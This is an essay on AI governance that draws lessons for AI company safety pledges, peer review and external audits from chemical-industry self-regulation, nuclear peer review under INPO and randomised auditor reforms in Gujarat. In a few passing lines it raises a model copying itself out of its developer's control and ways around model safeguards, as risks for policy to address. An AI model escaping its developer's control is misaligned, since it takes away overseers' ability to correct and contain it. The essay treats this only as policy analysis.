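The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the ten years. After 1990, however, the pace of improvement increased far more among non-members than among members. In one of King and Lenox's models, non-members' average yearly improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, compared with about 2 for members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to the companies outside it. They also acknowledge that members may have reported their emissions more fully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start.

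Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to address a problem that King and Lenox had left open. A company may join a programme because it finds it hard to cut pollution, in which case its slow progress would be little evidence of the programme's effect. To separate the two, they needed a factor that made a company more likely to join but had no other effect on the plant they were studying. For many plants, they drew this factor from the company's other plants.

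Suppose Dow joins Responsible Care partly because of local pressure over a plant in New Jersey. Its Louisiana plant is then in the programme too, for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. If the Louisiana plant does better or worse than similar plants owned by non-members, membership is the likely cause. The method fails if cleaner technology spreads from one plant to the other, but that error would make the programme look more helpful than it was.

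Gamper-Rabindran and Finger studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar non-member plants. Together, the plants were cutting this pollution by about 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to almost four years of reductions at that rate.

The size of that increase is uncertain. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier version of Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's paper, used fewer plants and measured pollution per employee. Its main result was not statistically significant, with a plausible range from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase. The evidence that the programme failed to reduce pollution is stronger than the evidence that it made pollution much worse.

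### Did members have fewer accidents?

The same two researchers then studied accidents over the same years, in largely the same industry, and found the opposite. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimates that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69.3%. The study counted accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital.

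Again they had to account for differences between the companies that chose to join and those that didn't. This time they used the share of a company's toxic releases that federal law already required it to control. A company with a high share had to clean up anyway, so it could join at little extra cost. Controls on chimney emissions should have no direct effect on whether a tank explodes.

This result is less certain than it looks from the headline figure. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's presentation *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* reports a higher raw accident rate at members' plants (1.59 per 100 a year) than at other plants (1.12). The estimated benefit depends on a calculation that members' plants would have had a rate of 4.31 without the programme, nearly four times that of non-members. Members did run larger and more hazardous plants, but that is a big difference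 to infer. The estimate is also statistically significant only at the lenient 10% level, and the effect on fatal accidents alone isn't significant even at that level.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran also used a simpler method, which pairs members' plants with non-members' plants that look similar in the data. This method can't correct for differences that the data don't record, but it still estimated a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year, or roughly 30% of the members' actual rate.

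The pollution and accident results can both be right. An explosion costs a company a lot in damage, compensation and insurance, and managers can prevent some accidents cheaply by giving safety more attention. Workers also have good reason to help. Cutting pollution often means rebuilding part of the plant, while much of the benefit goes to the neighbours. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran think the programme worked by getting senior managers to attend to safety, through the signed reports, the self-audits and the pressure from other chief executives. Such reminders are useful to companies that gain from acting on them but do little for those that would lose money.

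Accident prevention was close to a coordination problem, or a matter of plain inattention, while pollution was closer to a prisoner's dilemma. An unenforced AI pledge might therefore help most with harms that also fall on the company responsible, such as damage by a model to the company's own systems.

### A better reputation without cleaner plants

Responsible Care did achieve one of its aims. Barnett and King found that once it began, the average accident's damage to rivals' share prices became negligible. The improvement came from accidents at members' plants, which no longer hurt the rest of the industry as they had. Members got no more protection from other companies' accidents than non-members did, so their participation benefited the whole industry, including the companies that had stayed out.

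Barnett and King think better communication explains this. Members gave thousands of plant tours, told local officials about their risks and helped one another respond after accidents, and the association spent millions on advertising. A city manager who had toured an Exxon plant reported being less afraid of it. Barnett and King did not measure communication directly, and many other things affect share prices. They did check whether fading memories of Bhopal could be the cause, and found that the time since the disaster did not explain the pattern.

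If this is right, a programme can calm investors and neighbours whether or not its members become safer. It may also weaken the members' original motive for creating it. After Bhopal, companies pressed careless rivals to improve because a rival's accident would cost them money. Once that was no longer true, they had less reason to press. A joint AI pledge that reassured the public could have the same effect, particularly if outsiders took a signature as proof that a company was careful.

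### Adding outside certification

The criticism had consequences. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that an industry representative answered King and Lenox's findings by saying that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme included outside verification. King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal report had credited the research with a direct role in the reform. Barnett and King report that the association also disciplined some members for lax behaviour.

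Under the new rules, independent auditors visited each company's headquarters and plants. Certification began in 2005, and all members had to complete it by the end of 2007 and renew it every three years. This allowed another test of the programme, because non-members faced no such requirement. If certification worked, members should have improved more after 2005 than non-members did.

*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) made this comparison for 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) looked at 1,136 plants over the same period and found no significant effect on the probability or severity of accidents. Serious accidents are rare, so the study could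 have missed a modest improvement.

It probably matters that the auditors certified only that a company had a system for setting goals, pursuing them and reviewing its progress. They did not hold it to any level of emissions, so a dirty plant with good procedures could pass. Government rules also grew to cover more of the activities that Responsible Care required, from 13% in 1988 to 75% by 2002, which left certification less to add.

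The result therefore doesn't show that outside checks are useless. ISO 14001, the international environmental management standard on which the association modelled its certification, has a better record, and some studies found that certified plants cut pollution more than uncertified ones. Potoski and Prakash suggest that its audits discourage companies from deliberately breaking the rules, while its procedures help them find violations they had missed. The AI accord's external auditors will also assess controls. If they check only whether each company has controls and follows them, a company with lax limits could do well.

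### Ski resorts, power companies and the United Nations

Responsible Care might be an unusual case. In 2003 Michael Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared it with the programmes of three other American trade associations, in chemical distribution, textiles, and forest products and paper. They found that dirtier companies were more likely to join where the association could not credibly threaten to expel members, but found no such tendency where it could. This pattern is consistent with companies joining weak schemes for appearances, though with only four programmes, other differences between the industries could explain it.

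American ski resorts set up the Sustainable Slopes programme in 2000 with no specific environmental standards, outside oversight or penalties. Jorge Rivera and Peter de Leon compared western ski areas using grades from environmental groups, and found in 2004 that participants had lower grades than non-participants. A follow-up study after five years found that participants did better than non-participants at conserving natural resources such as water and energy, but no better overall. Barnett and King cite these studies, along with those of the chemical industry, as evidence that members of such schemes are often no better than outsiders.

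The electric utilities' Climate Challenge, which ran from 1995 to 2000, shows more clearly how members differed. The utilities agreed with the US Department of Energy to reduce greenhouse gas emissions voluntarily. Magali Delmas and Maria Montes-Sancho (2010) found no significant difference overall between participants and non-participants, but this result hid a split among the participants. Companies that joined at the start did more than later joiners, which tended to take part symbolically. The early joiners had been under more political pressure in their home states and had closer ties to the trade association.

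The United Nations Global Compact asks companies to support principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption, and to report on their progress. It can remove companies that don't report, but it doesn't verify the reports. Daniel Berliner and Aseem Prakash (2015) studied about 3,000 American companies from 2000 to 2010. Members did worse than non-members on costly matters and better only on superficial ones. AI companies similarly tend to do best on the promises that cost them least.

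### Why the worst members stay bad

A weak scheme can end up with members who do little, for several reasons. Bad companies may join to deflect criticism (adverse selection), members may slacken once they are in (moral hazard), and some companies, especially late joiners, may sign and do nothing (free riding). Lenox (2004) discusses these problems in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*.

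The explanation that companies join for cover has the broadest support. Poor performers were over-represented in Responsible Care and Sustainable Slopes, and Lenox and Nash link this to the absence of a real threat of expulsion. In the earlier version of Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's paper, members' plants had much higher pollution per employee in a simple comparison, but most of the gap disappeared once the analysis corrected for the kind of company that joined. The evidence is stronger on who belonged than on why. A polluting company may join for cover, to learn how to improve, or because regulators are pressing it.

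To detect this among AI companies, one would look at their conduct before they signed. If the companies with the weakest safeguards are the most eager to sign, particularly after an incident, and then cite the pledge when regulators or journalists question them, they are probably using it as cover. A poor score after signing isn't enough to show this. AI companies have also usually signed at government-arranged events, so the list of signatories partly reflects whom the governments wanted there.

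The idea that companies slacken after joining has mixed support. The published pollution study supports it, finding that members did worse than similar companies outside. King and Lenox's evidence is weaker, and the accident study is evidence against it. An AI company that slackened would do less after signing than before, for instance by running shorter tests before release or having fewer people work on safety. The leading companies have weakened their promises to pause since Seoul, but competition alone could have caused that. To tell whether the pledge contributed, one would need to know whether similar companies that signed nothing weakened theirs less.

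The utilities' programme provides the clearest evidence of companies signing late without acting. In King and Lenox's second model, companies that joined Responsible Care after 1990 showed no significant change in performance afterwards, which is consistent with this pattern. The later signatories of the White House commitments also scored lower than the first group, but many of them were in a different kind of business. A late signatory that published a framework and then changed nothing about its tests, staff or releases would be stronger evidence.

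These explanations call for different remedies. Entry rules can keep out a company that wants membership as cover for poor conduct, but they don't stop a good member from slackening later. Preventing that takes repeated checks. A company that signs and does nothing may need only a deadline and someone to notice if it misses the date.

### How far the comparison goes

The chemical studies covered thousands of plants, with ten years or more of emissions data and a large group of non-members for comparison. An AI pledge has between six and 20 signatories, and few companies outside it are similar enough to compare. A policy change by one signatory can shift the group's average. No law requires AI companies to report a figure like pounds of arsenic, and there may never be such a figure for the chance that a model helps someone make a weapon. Even the chemical data had gaps, since companies reported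 their own emissions.

Pollution also adds up across plants, so the studies mostly measure the effect on the average member, which reveals little about the worst one. In an earlier version of their study, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found that Responsible Care had a less harmful effect on initially dirty plants than on cleaner ones, which may mean that the dirty plants' managers felt some pressure or learned from the others. But the programme significantly reduced pollution per employee in only about 1% of cases among members' plants.

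AI companies have some advantages over the chemical industry. There are few of them, most are well known, and journalists and researchers watch each one closely, so a company that fell short of its pledge would be easier to notice than one of 180 chemical companies. King and Lenox note that the nuclear power industry, which had fewer companies and a regulator backing its peer reviews, did better than the chemical industry.

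## Does review by peers bring up the weakest member?

The chemical companies in Responsible Care assessed themselves, while American nuclear utilities chose peer review. In peer review, people from other members inspect a member's practice under agreed rules. The utilities have continued it for more than forty years.

In March 1979, an accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted a reactor's core. A presidential commission investigated, and by the end of the year the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Their motive resembled that of the chemical companies after Bhopal. Executives felt that a bad accident at any plant could ruin them all, and Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the standard history of the institute, takes its title from that fear.

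### From the inspection to the insurance bill

INPO describes its own methods in a chapter of the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). INPO has about 375 staff, some of them on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and a budget of about $110 million, mostly from members' dues. INPO and its members write standards that often go beyond federal rules.

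Each plant receives a visit about every two years. A full review traditionally involves 18 to 25 experts, and a smaller team comes midway between full reviews. The teams include staff from other plants, and the institute expected to borrow about 650 of them for short assignments in 2025. Teams study the plant's data before they arrive. On site, they watch people work and put operating crews through simulated emergencies.

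At the end of the review, the team gives the plant an overall rating from 1 (best) to 5 and presents its findings to the utility's chief executive in person. It often includes problems it suspects but can't yet prove, so that the company can act before they cause an incident. Members may not share the report outside their organisations or use what they learn from the institute for competitive advantage. Confidentiality makes it easier for staff to be frank, but it also prevents the public from checking whether the institute is too lenient.

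Chief executives of nuclear utilities learn how their peers' plants rate. At an annual conference they attend a closed session that ranks plants from best to worst, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. In the period Rees describes, the president of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) showed a room full of chief executives the ratings for each utility. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, lists numerical grades, confidentiality, industry pressure and insurance rates among the reasons the system works.

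The insurance comes from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which the utilities own jointly. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) explains that a utility must belong to INPO to buy a NEIL policy, and that INPO's inspections affect the premiums. If a badly run plant has an accident, the other members help pay for the damage, so they have a reason to charge such plants more. Federal rules require operators to carry property insurance, which makes it hard for a utility to leave the arrangement.

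If a utility ignores INPO, the institute's head takes the matter to the utility's chief executive, then to its board, and can finally suspend the utility's membership. The NRC's power to shut a plant backs up these steps. INPO tells a utility about problems that the utility must report by law, and makes sure the NRC hears of a violation if the utility stays silent. Trout cites research by Rees and Neil Gunningham, who argue that self-regulation lasts in this industry partly because stricter regulation remains a threat.

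### Three years of warnings at Peach Bottom

Philadelphia Electric's two-reactor plant at Peach Bottom, Pennsylvania, was a test of these pressures in the 1980s. In January 1988 Zack Pate, INPO's president, set out the history in a long letter to the company's board. John Austin, the utility's president, forwarded it to the NRC with a covering letter (Austin 1988), which put a normally confidential record in the regulator's files.

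In December 1984 INPO's inspectors told Austin and the chief executive, James Everett, that they had found performance declining. They came back a year later, sooner than usual, and gave the plant a 5. Pate wrote to Everett that standards were "unacceptably low", and in April 1986 he met Everett and Austin privately after operators mishandled a control rod. That October inspectors found some improvement, and INPO improved the rating from 5 to 4.

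On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered both reactors to shut down after General Electric engineers reported that operators were sleeping on duty. Philadelphia Electric had hired the engineers to make its operators more professional, and they had first complained to managers without success. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) states that the regulator no longer had "reasonable assurance" of safe operation at the time. In later interviews, people who had worked on the shifts described video games, rubber-band fights and one occasion when everybody in the control room was asleep.

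INPO had identified the plant as a problem more than two years before the NRC closed it. But its inspectors missed the worst conduct there, probably because crews stayed awake when they knew inspectors were in the building, and they raised the plant's rating less than five months before the shutdown. Pate concluded that conduct at the plant had been worse than the company had told INPO.

The institute pressed harder after the plant was shut. In August 1987 Pate told a committee of the board that the company's basic approach to running nuclear plants had not changed. In September the inspectors rated Peach Bottom 5 again. When they presented their findings in October, Everett asked, in effect, why they were telling him about all these problems when the company had just reorganised.

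In a letter of January 1988, Pate called the operators' behaviour "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and blamed senior management for it. He wrote that operators and plant managers had lost their jobs, but that apparently nobody at headquarters had been held accountable. He asked the company to give copies of the letter to NEIL, the plant's other owners and the heads of the NRC.

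Austin resigned on 3 February, according to the *Peach Bottom Chronology* compiled by Three Mile Island Alert, a local watchdog group. Two weeks later a neighbouring utility lent Philadelphia Electric its head of nuclear operations, Corbin McNeill, to do the same job there (NRC, *Philadelphia Electric Co. Realignment of Nuclear Management*, 1988). In March Philadelphia Electric announced that Everett would retire and McNeill would stay (NRC, *Philadelphia Electric Company (PECO) Nuclear Management Update*, 1988).

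Trout writes that the institute brought about the dismissals by leaking damaging information to the NRC. The letter itself suggests a more open disclosure, since Pate asked the company to give it to the NRC and Austin did. The institute's influence is also hard to separate from the NRC's. The NRC had already rejected the company's claim that the trouble lay mainly at the plant, and in a later assessment it attributed the company's full response to "considerable prodding by the NRC and other outside organizations."

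Still, Pate told the board in detail that its own executives were the problem, and within three months both had left or were leaving. The institute had given the same executives much the same criticism for more than two years while the plant was running and earning money, but it became effective only when the plant was closed and the regulator would not let it reopen.

### How much safer did the plants become?

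According to INPO's account in the NRC report, unplanned shutdowns have become much rarer, safety systems work more reliably, and far fewer plants now fall into the lower rating categories. The drop in low ratings matters most for the weakest member, although INPO rates its own members. In *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), an INPO executive says that just under 70% of plants are in the category that needs the least attention. The target is 90% by 2030.

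Other measures also improved. The average American reactor produced about 56% of its maximum output in 1980, 66% in 1990 and 88% in 2000. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. Output reflects safety only indirectly, in that a plant that keeps breaking down produces less electricity.

INPO was only one of several things that changed. After Three Mile Island, the NRC tightened its rules on training and control rooms. Operators gained experience, and some troubled plants closed, which raised the average without making any plant better. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, credits the utilities' own culture, the NRC, INPO, and the NRC's decision to concentrate on the largest risks.

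Market reform also helped. From the late 1990s, many utilities sold their reactors to companies that charged market prices for power and lost money whenever a reactor stood idle. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that deregulation and consolidation raised reactors' operating performance by about 10%, mainly through fewer and shorter outages. Catherine Hausman found in 2014 that safety also improved after such sales.

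Those economists could compare reactors that changed hands with reactors that didn't. Nobody can make the same comparison for INPO, because every American nuclear utility belongs to it. Rees's history gives good evidence of how the pressure works on executives, but it can't show what the plants would have done without that pressure. After operators' errors increased in 2016, INPO made more than 20 visits, mainly to plants that had contributed to the increase. It reports that performance then improved, but plants chosen after a bad period often improve anyway.

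The system has also failed badly since Peach Bottom. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking fluid had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor vessel's steel. The previous autumn, NRC staff had prepared an order to shut the plant for inspection, but senior officials held off, partly to spare the owner the cost, according to SEJ's *U.S. Nuclear Regulator Lets Industry Write Rules*. More than twenty years of peer review had not prevented the damage either. In 2003 INPO began visits to check for this kind of corrosion.

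On balance, INPO probably raised the standard of the worst plants, because it found them early and had ways to press them to improve. The evidence isn't strong enough to estimate by how much.

### Reviews that cost nothing and reviews that do

A review that isn't backed by an insurer or a regulator may mostly improve what people promise. In 2016 the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested this in a laboratory game modelled on the Paris climate agreement, under which countries make pledges and review one another's efforts. Each player proposed a group target, pledged an amount, and then decided how much to contribute. In some groups, the players also reviewed one another.

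Review raised targets and pledges much more than contributions, and where contributions did rise, the effect was fairly small. A player could avoid criticism for a low pledge by pledging more, which was free, but keeping the pledge cost money. The experiment added each group's contributions together, so it doesn't directly show how review affects the lowest contributor. But if review raises the average so little, it would need to have an unusually strong effect on the lowest contributor to protect a weakest-link good.

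Governments run a peer review with stronger enforcement. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries set up in 1989, sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Experts from other countries visit a member, rate its laws, and separately rate how well those laws work. The members discuss the report and then publish it. A country with poor results gets time to improve, and if it doesn't, the task force can put it on a public "grey list". Members can be listed too, as Turkey was from 2021 to 2024.

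The task force can't fine anyone, but banks and investors penalize a listed country by checking business with it more closely or avoiding it. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in a 2021 paper for the International Monetary Fund that listing reduces the capital flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of its GDP. The political scientist Julia Morse found in 2019 that listed countries were quicker to make terrorist financing a crime.

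However, changing a law is easier than catching money launderers. The task force reported in 2022 that countries had satisfactorily adopted 76% of its recommendations, up from 36% in 2012, but that the measures still worked poorly in most countries. Even an expensive penalty can improve written rules faster than conduct, so reviewers have to check both.

### What the Frontier Model Forum does

AI companies have no equivalent of INPO. The closest is the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for the largest American developers. It publishes technical reports on how to put a safety framework into practice, including how to set thresholds, test for dangerous capabilities, choose safeguards and use outside assessors. The reports correspond roughly to INPO's standards, but the Forum doesn't rate its members against them.

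In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about flaws in their models (such as ways around safeguards), threats from attackers, and worrying new capabilities. It focuses on risks to national security and public safety. Sharing this information is useful because a trick that defeats one company's safeguards may well work on another's. But the Forum has not published the full agreement, so outsiders can't tell which disclosures are mandatory.

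INPO's rules are much firmer than the Forum's. A utility must share a first record of the most urgent kind of event within six INPO business days. If INPO then issues one of its two most serious kinds of report, every member must act on the recommendations, and inspectors check for this on their next visit. The Forum's agreement, as announced, gives members no right to inspect one another. Trout thinks the Forum has "a very long way to go" to become an INPO.

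OpenAI and Anthropic came closer to peer review in the summer of 2025, when each tested the other's released models and published the results. Each relaxed some of its safeguards so the other could test the underlying model. Anthropic found that two of OpenAI's models were more willing than its own to help with simulated misuse, and OpenAI found that Anthropic's models often refused to answer factual questions when they were unsure. Neither company examined how the other decides whether a model is safe to release, and the two were already the most highly rated developers.

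Peer review can't raise the standards of a lagging company that stays outside the Forum. The Forum had six members when it announced the agreement, and xAI, Mistral and Z.ai were not among them.

### What reviewers could examine at an AI company

Peer review would be most useful for examining what companies don't publish. A team could choose a recent model and trace the decision to release it, including which tests the company ran, what they found, who saw the results and whether anybody overruled a warning. After releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI argued that its framework's wording was ambiguous, and outsiders had only the company's explanation. Reviewers could have read the internal records from before the release to see whether anyone had interpreted the rule that way.

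Security suits peer review even better, since a company that describes its defences in public may help a thief. Reviewers could check how many employees can copy a model's weights, or try to smuggle out a harmless file of the same size. They could also look at how long the company took to notice each past incident, when it told the other signatories, and whether it had learned from similar incidents elsewhere.

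Most of this doesn't require access to the company's methods for training models. Test results are more sensitive, because they can reveal how good an unreleased model is. A permanent staff could see those results, while visitors from rival companies look only at procedures and past incidents. The staff would work on the company's premises and sign nondisclosure agreements. Developers of new reactors compete for investors and guard their designs, and Gallier reports that INPO is negotiating similar agreements with some of them just to be able to talk.

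The small number of companies makes this harder. INPO can draw inspectors from dozens of plants, and many utilities don't compete with the one they inspect. Among the six signatories of the White House accord, nearly every visiting reviewer would come from a rival, who might exaggerate a fault, or overlook it in the hope of the same favour later. A permanent staff with its own reputation to protect would reduce both risks, though the industry would still pay their salaries. INPO's board consists of utility executives. The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* explains that INPO balances them with a council drawn mainly from outside the industry, but this council can only give advice.

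Reviewers would also have to visit more often. A visit every two years suits a reactor that runs for decades, but an AI company may release several models in that time. INPO now monitors plants' data continuously between visits, and an AI institute would probably need to do the same with test results and incident reports.

Embarrassment in front of peers may also work less well among the heads of AI companies. Utility executives broadly agreed on what a well-run plant looked like, but AI company heads disagree in public about how dangerous their models are. One who thinks a rival's standards are excessive may not mind a low grade from that rival. Shared reputation can also encourage concealment. Trout recounts that when the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging facts about both companies began to come out, and other plant owners pressed them to settle.

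### Replacing the insurer and the regulator

Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, proposes that governments require the main AI developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a mutual insurer that the developers own together. The insurer would inspect its members and charge careless ones more. Joint ownership matters to Trout's argument because a commercial insurer already covered nuclear operators' liability to the public before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and this did not prevent it. Since 1975 the law had also required operators to share the cost of one another's largest accidents, but they paid only after an accident, so careless operators paid no more in advance.

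An AI insurer would struggle to set premiums because there have been no catastrophes from which to estimate the risk. It could still tie them to the results of inspections, such as whether a company's weights were well guarded. But premiums can't have much influence on a company that expects to earn billions from an early release. NEIL's premiums didn't stop the Peach Bottom plant from getting worse, even though NEIL had asked for INPO's evaluation reports since 1984.

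No AI company faces anything like the NRC's March 1987 order to shut down Peach Bottom. Under the White House accord, a company can ignore a damning review and keep its models on sale. The companies could promise one another to hold back any model that fails a review, which would at least make a breach obvious. But they would have to agree to this without a regulator threatening them, and competition law restricts what rivals may decide together. The Peach Bottom case suggests that a company's management can resist pressure from its peers for years as long as the company can stay in business.

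### Agreeing in advance what to do

Mengesha proposes a standing arrangement to address a different weakness. Safety frameworks focus on preventing a disaster, and leave companies to work out a joint response only after one has begun. For example, a model might copy itself out of its developer's control without becoming more capable. The developer, the cloud companies and the government would then each have to guess what the others were about to do.

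Mengesha's remedy is a Scenario Response Registry. An independent panel would write scenarios, and AI developers, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan in a standard format. Each plan would list the triggers for action, the steps the organisation would then take and the resources it had set aside. The registry's staff would compare the plans and point out gaps, such as two companies that each expect the other to warn the public. Exercises and real incidents would show where the scenarios needed revision.

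A public authority would run the registry, so this isn't peer review in INPO's sense. But Mengesha suggests that a group of AI companies could start with a smaller version, which would need only some scenarios, willing participants, a reviewer for the plans and regular exercises. The Frontier Model Forum could plausibly do that. Emergency plans reveal less about a company's products than its test results do, and a company has little commercial reason to want its rivals confused during a disaster.

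The proposal would also give companies some of the information that players in the minimum-effort game lacked when they chose how much to risk. If a company knows how its rivals intend to respond to a dangerous model, it has less reason to assume the worst of them. But Mengesha acknowledges that organisations may file detailed plans that they have neither the means nor the intention to carry out. Pate thought many of the steps in Philadelphia Electric's recovery plan were necessary, but he didn't expect the changes to last.

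Mengesha therefore wants participants to put up a bond, or buy insurance, that they would lose if they failed to act when their own trigger occurred. Companies with good plans could earn access to public computing resources or government contracts. But a company that stands to lose a bond has a reason to set its trigger so high that it never has to act, much as it can set a high threshold under the Seoul commitments. Reviewers would have to judge the triggers as well as the plans, and run exercises to test whether a company can carry out its plan.

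## Do outside audits and public scores expose a laggard?

An outside audit is an inspection by a body that is neither the company nor a competitor. Unlike a reviewer from a rival, an outside auditor has no competing product to protect. But an AI company is likely to choose and pay its own auditor.

### What the accord's signatories agreed in December 2026

On 3 December the six signatories of the White House accord set deadlines for their promises. By 31 December 2026 each company will form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical safety controls, according to Stan. By 31 January 2027 each will have minimum internal standards for those controls. The Jerusalem Post quotes the White House as saying each company "will aim to" have an independent board committee review its compliance by the same date.

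A company can meet the first deadline, for hiring an auditor, by signing a contract on New Year's Eve, because there is no deadline for finishing the audit. The auditor has to assess whether the company's controls work, but the company doesn't need minimum standards for them until a month after the hiring deadline. The board committee may also meet before the auditor has any findings.

The standards are internal, so each company can write its own. One company might require staff to investigate an alarm from its monitoring system within an hour, and another within a month. An auditor could truthfully report that both companies met their own standards.

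Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't specify who may audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would benefit from rules that favour established auditors, but the gaps are real. In one of Desai's examples, an auditor checks controls it helped design. In another, the audit contract leaves out major risks, and customers mistake a favourable report on the rest for approval of the whole system.

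The accord also doesn't set up a common fund or a body to appoint auditors, so each company will presumably choose and pay its own. It doesn't require anyone to publish the findings, and it doesn't require the company to withdraw a model after a bad report.

### What happened when polluters chose their own auditors

The best evidence on why it matters who pays the auditor comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year randomised experiment there with the state's pollution regulator, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

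Since 1996, the most polluting plants had needed an environmental audit every year. Each plant in the study hired and paid a private audit firm, which visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and sent its report to the plant and the regulator. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its licence.

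In practice, plants could shop for a lenient auditor. They paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors can't have taken all the required measurements.

To check the reports, the researchers sent independent technical teams to measure the same pollutants at some of the plants. Under the ordinary system, 29% of audits wrongly reported pollution within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they looked plausible and attracted little attention. For airborne particles, 59% of plants broke the law but ordinary audits cited only 7%, according to *Unique study reduces pollution in India* (2013).

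The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half kept the ordinary system, and the researchers changed four things for the rest:

1. **Random assignment.** The researchers picked each plant's auditor by lot, and the plant could not replace it.
2. **Payment from a common pool.** Auditors received 45,000 rupees per audit whatever they reported, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
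3. **Repeat checks.** Staff from engineering colleges came back unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the audit.
4. **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the half of the auditors whose readings best matched the repeat checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

These changes cut false reports of compliance by 80%, or 23 percentage points. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly at the plants that had not hired them, so the improvement didn't come from attracting better auditors.

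Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't tell how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but they had no randomised comparison for that step. They also think that the parts needed one another. Without repeat checks, for example, auditors might have kept a higher fee without doing better audits.

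### Why the dirtiest plants cleaned up

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules, and almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The size of the average effect is uncertain because a few extremely dirty plants in the ordinary group influenced it. Capping the most extreme readings shrank the effect by a third to a half.

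Duflo and colleagues explain this pattern by how the regulator punished violations. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its power in fewer than 10% of cases when the plant exceeded a limit by less than half, but in over 70% of cases when it was at more than ten times the limit. An honest audit was therefore a serious threat only to the worst polluters, and they were the ones that responded.

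Better audits changed the worst performers most, which is encouraging for anyone trying to raise a laggard's standards. But the audits had this effect because the regulator could act on the reports. Plants only moderately over the limit faced much less risk from an honest audit and changed little.

In the first year, about 28% of plants avoided the audit and filed no report, even though the penalty could be closure. Among plants in the ordinary system, the researchers found signs that the especially dirty ones tended not to file. A list of audited companies can therefore look better than the industry as a whole.

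Gujarat later adopted part of the scheme. In 2015 its regulator began to require random assignment, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* by J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* reports that the new rules also require somebody to double-check auditors' work.

### What AI companies could copy

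The accord's signatories could copy random assignment and pooled payment without waiting for better science. Each company would pay into a fund, and an independent body would assign auditors at random from an approved list. Reassigning them every year would waste effort, because a new auditor needs time to learn how a company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for such cases.

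The approved list would be short, which creates another problem. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, note that auditors want to keep large clients, and that a small firm may get much of its income from one of them. With only six signatories, an auditor that lost one client would have few other potential clients. Even an auditor chosen by lot might be lenient with a company that could later buy its consulting or model testing, so the scheme would also have to restrict such work.

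The repeat checks would be harder to copy. In Gujarat, both teams used the same methods to measure the same substances at the same outlet, and the law set a limit. For one common measure of organic waste, the limit was 30 milligrams per litre, and the repeat checks averaged 191 at plants whose waste water got no further treatment. If an auditor reported 29 and the second team found 191 a few days later, an innocent explanation was unlikely.

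Auditors have no agreed way to measure the chance that an AI model will help somebody build a weapon or escape its developer's control. Two competent teams can test the same model and disagree because one is better at drawing out its abilities or because they interpret the results differently. Paying auditors based on whether their results match a second team's could therefore discourage unusual tests, which may be the ones that find something new.

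Other facts about an AI company are almost as easy to recheck as a plant's waste water. A second team could count how many employees can copy a model's weights, confirm the date of a safety test or see whether a warning reached the board. Repeat checks would work best on these procedural and security questions. Unannounced visits would help too. The Gujarat plants knew the dates of the ordinary audits and could run their filters just for the visit.

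### Checking a company against its own framework

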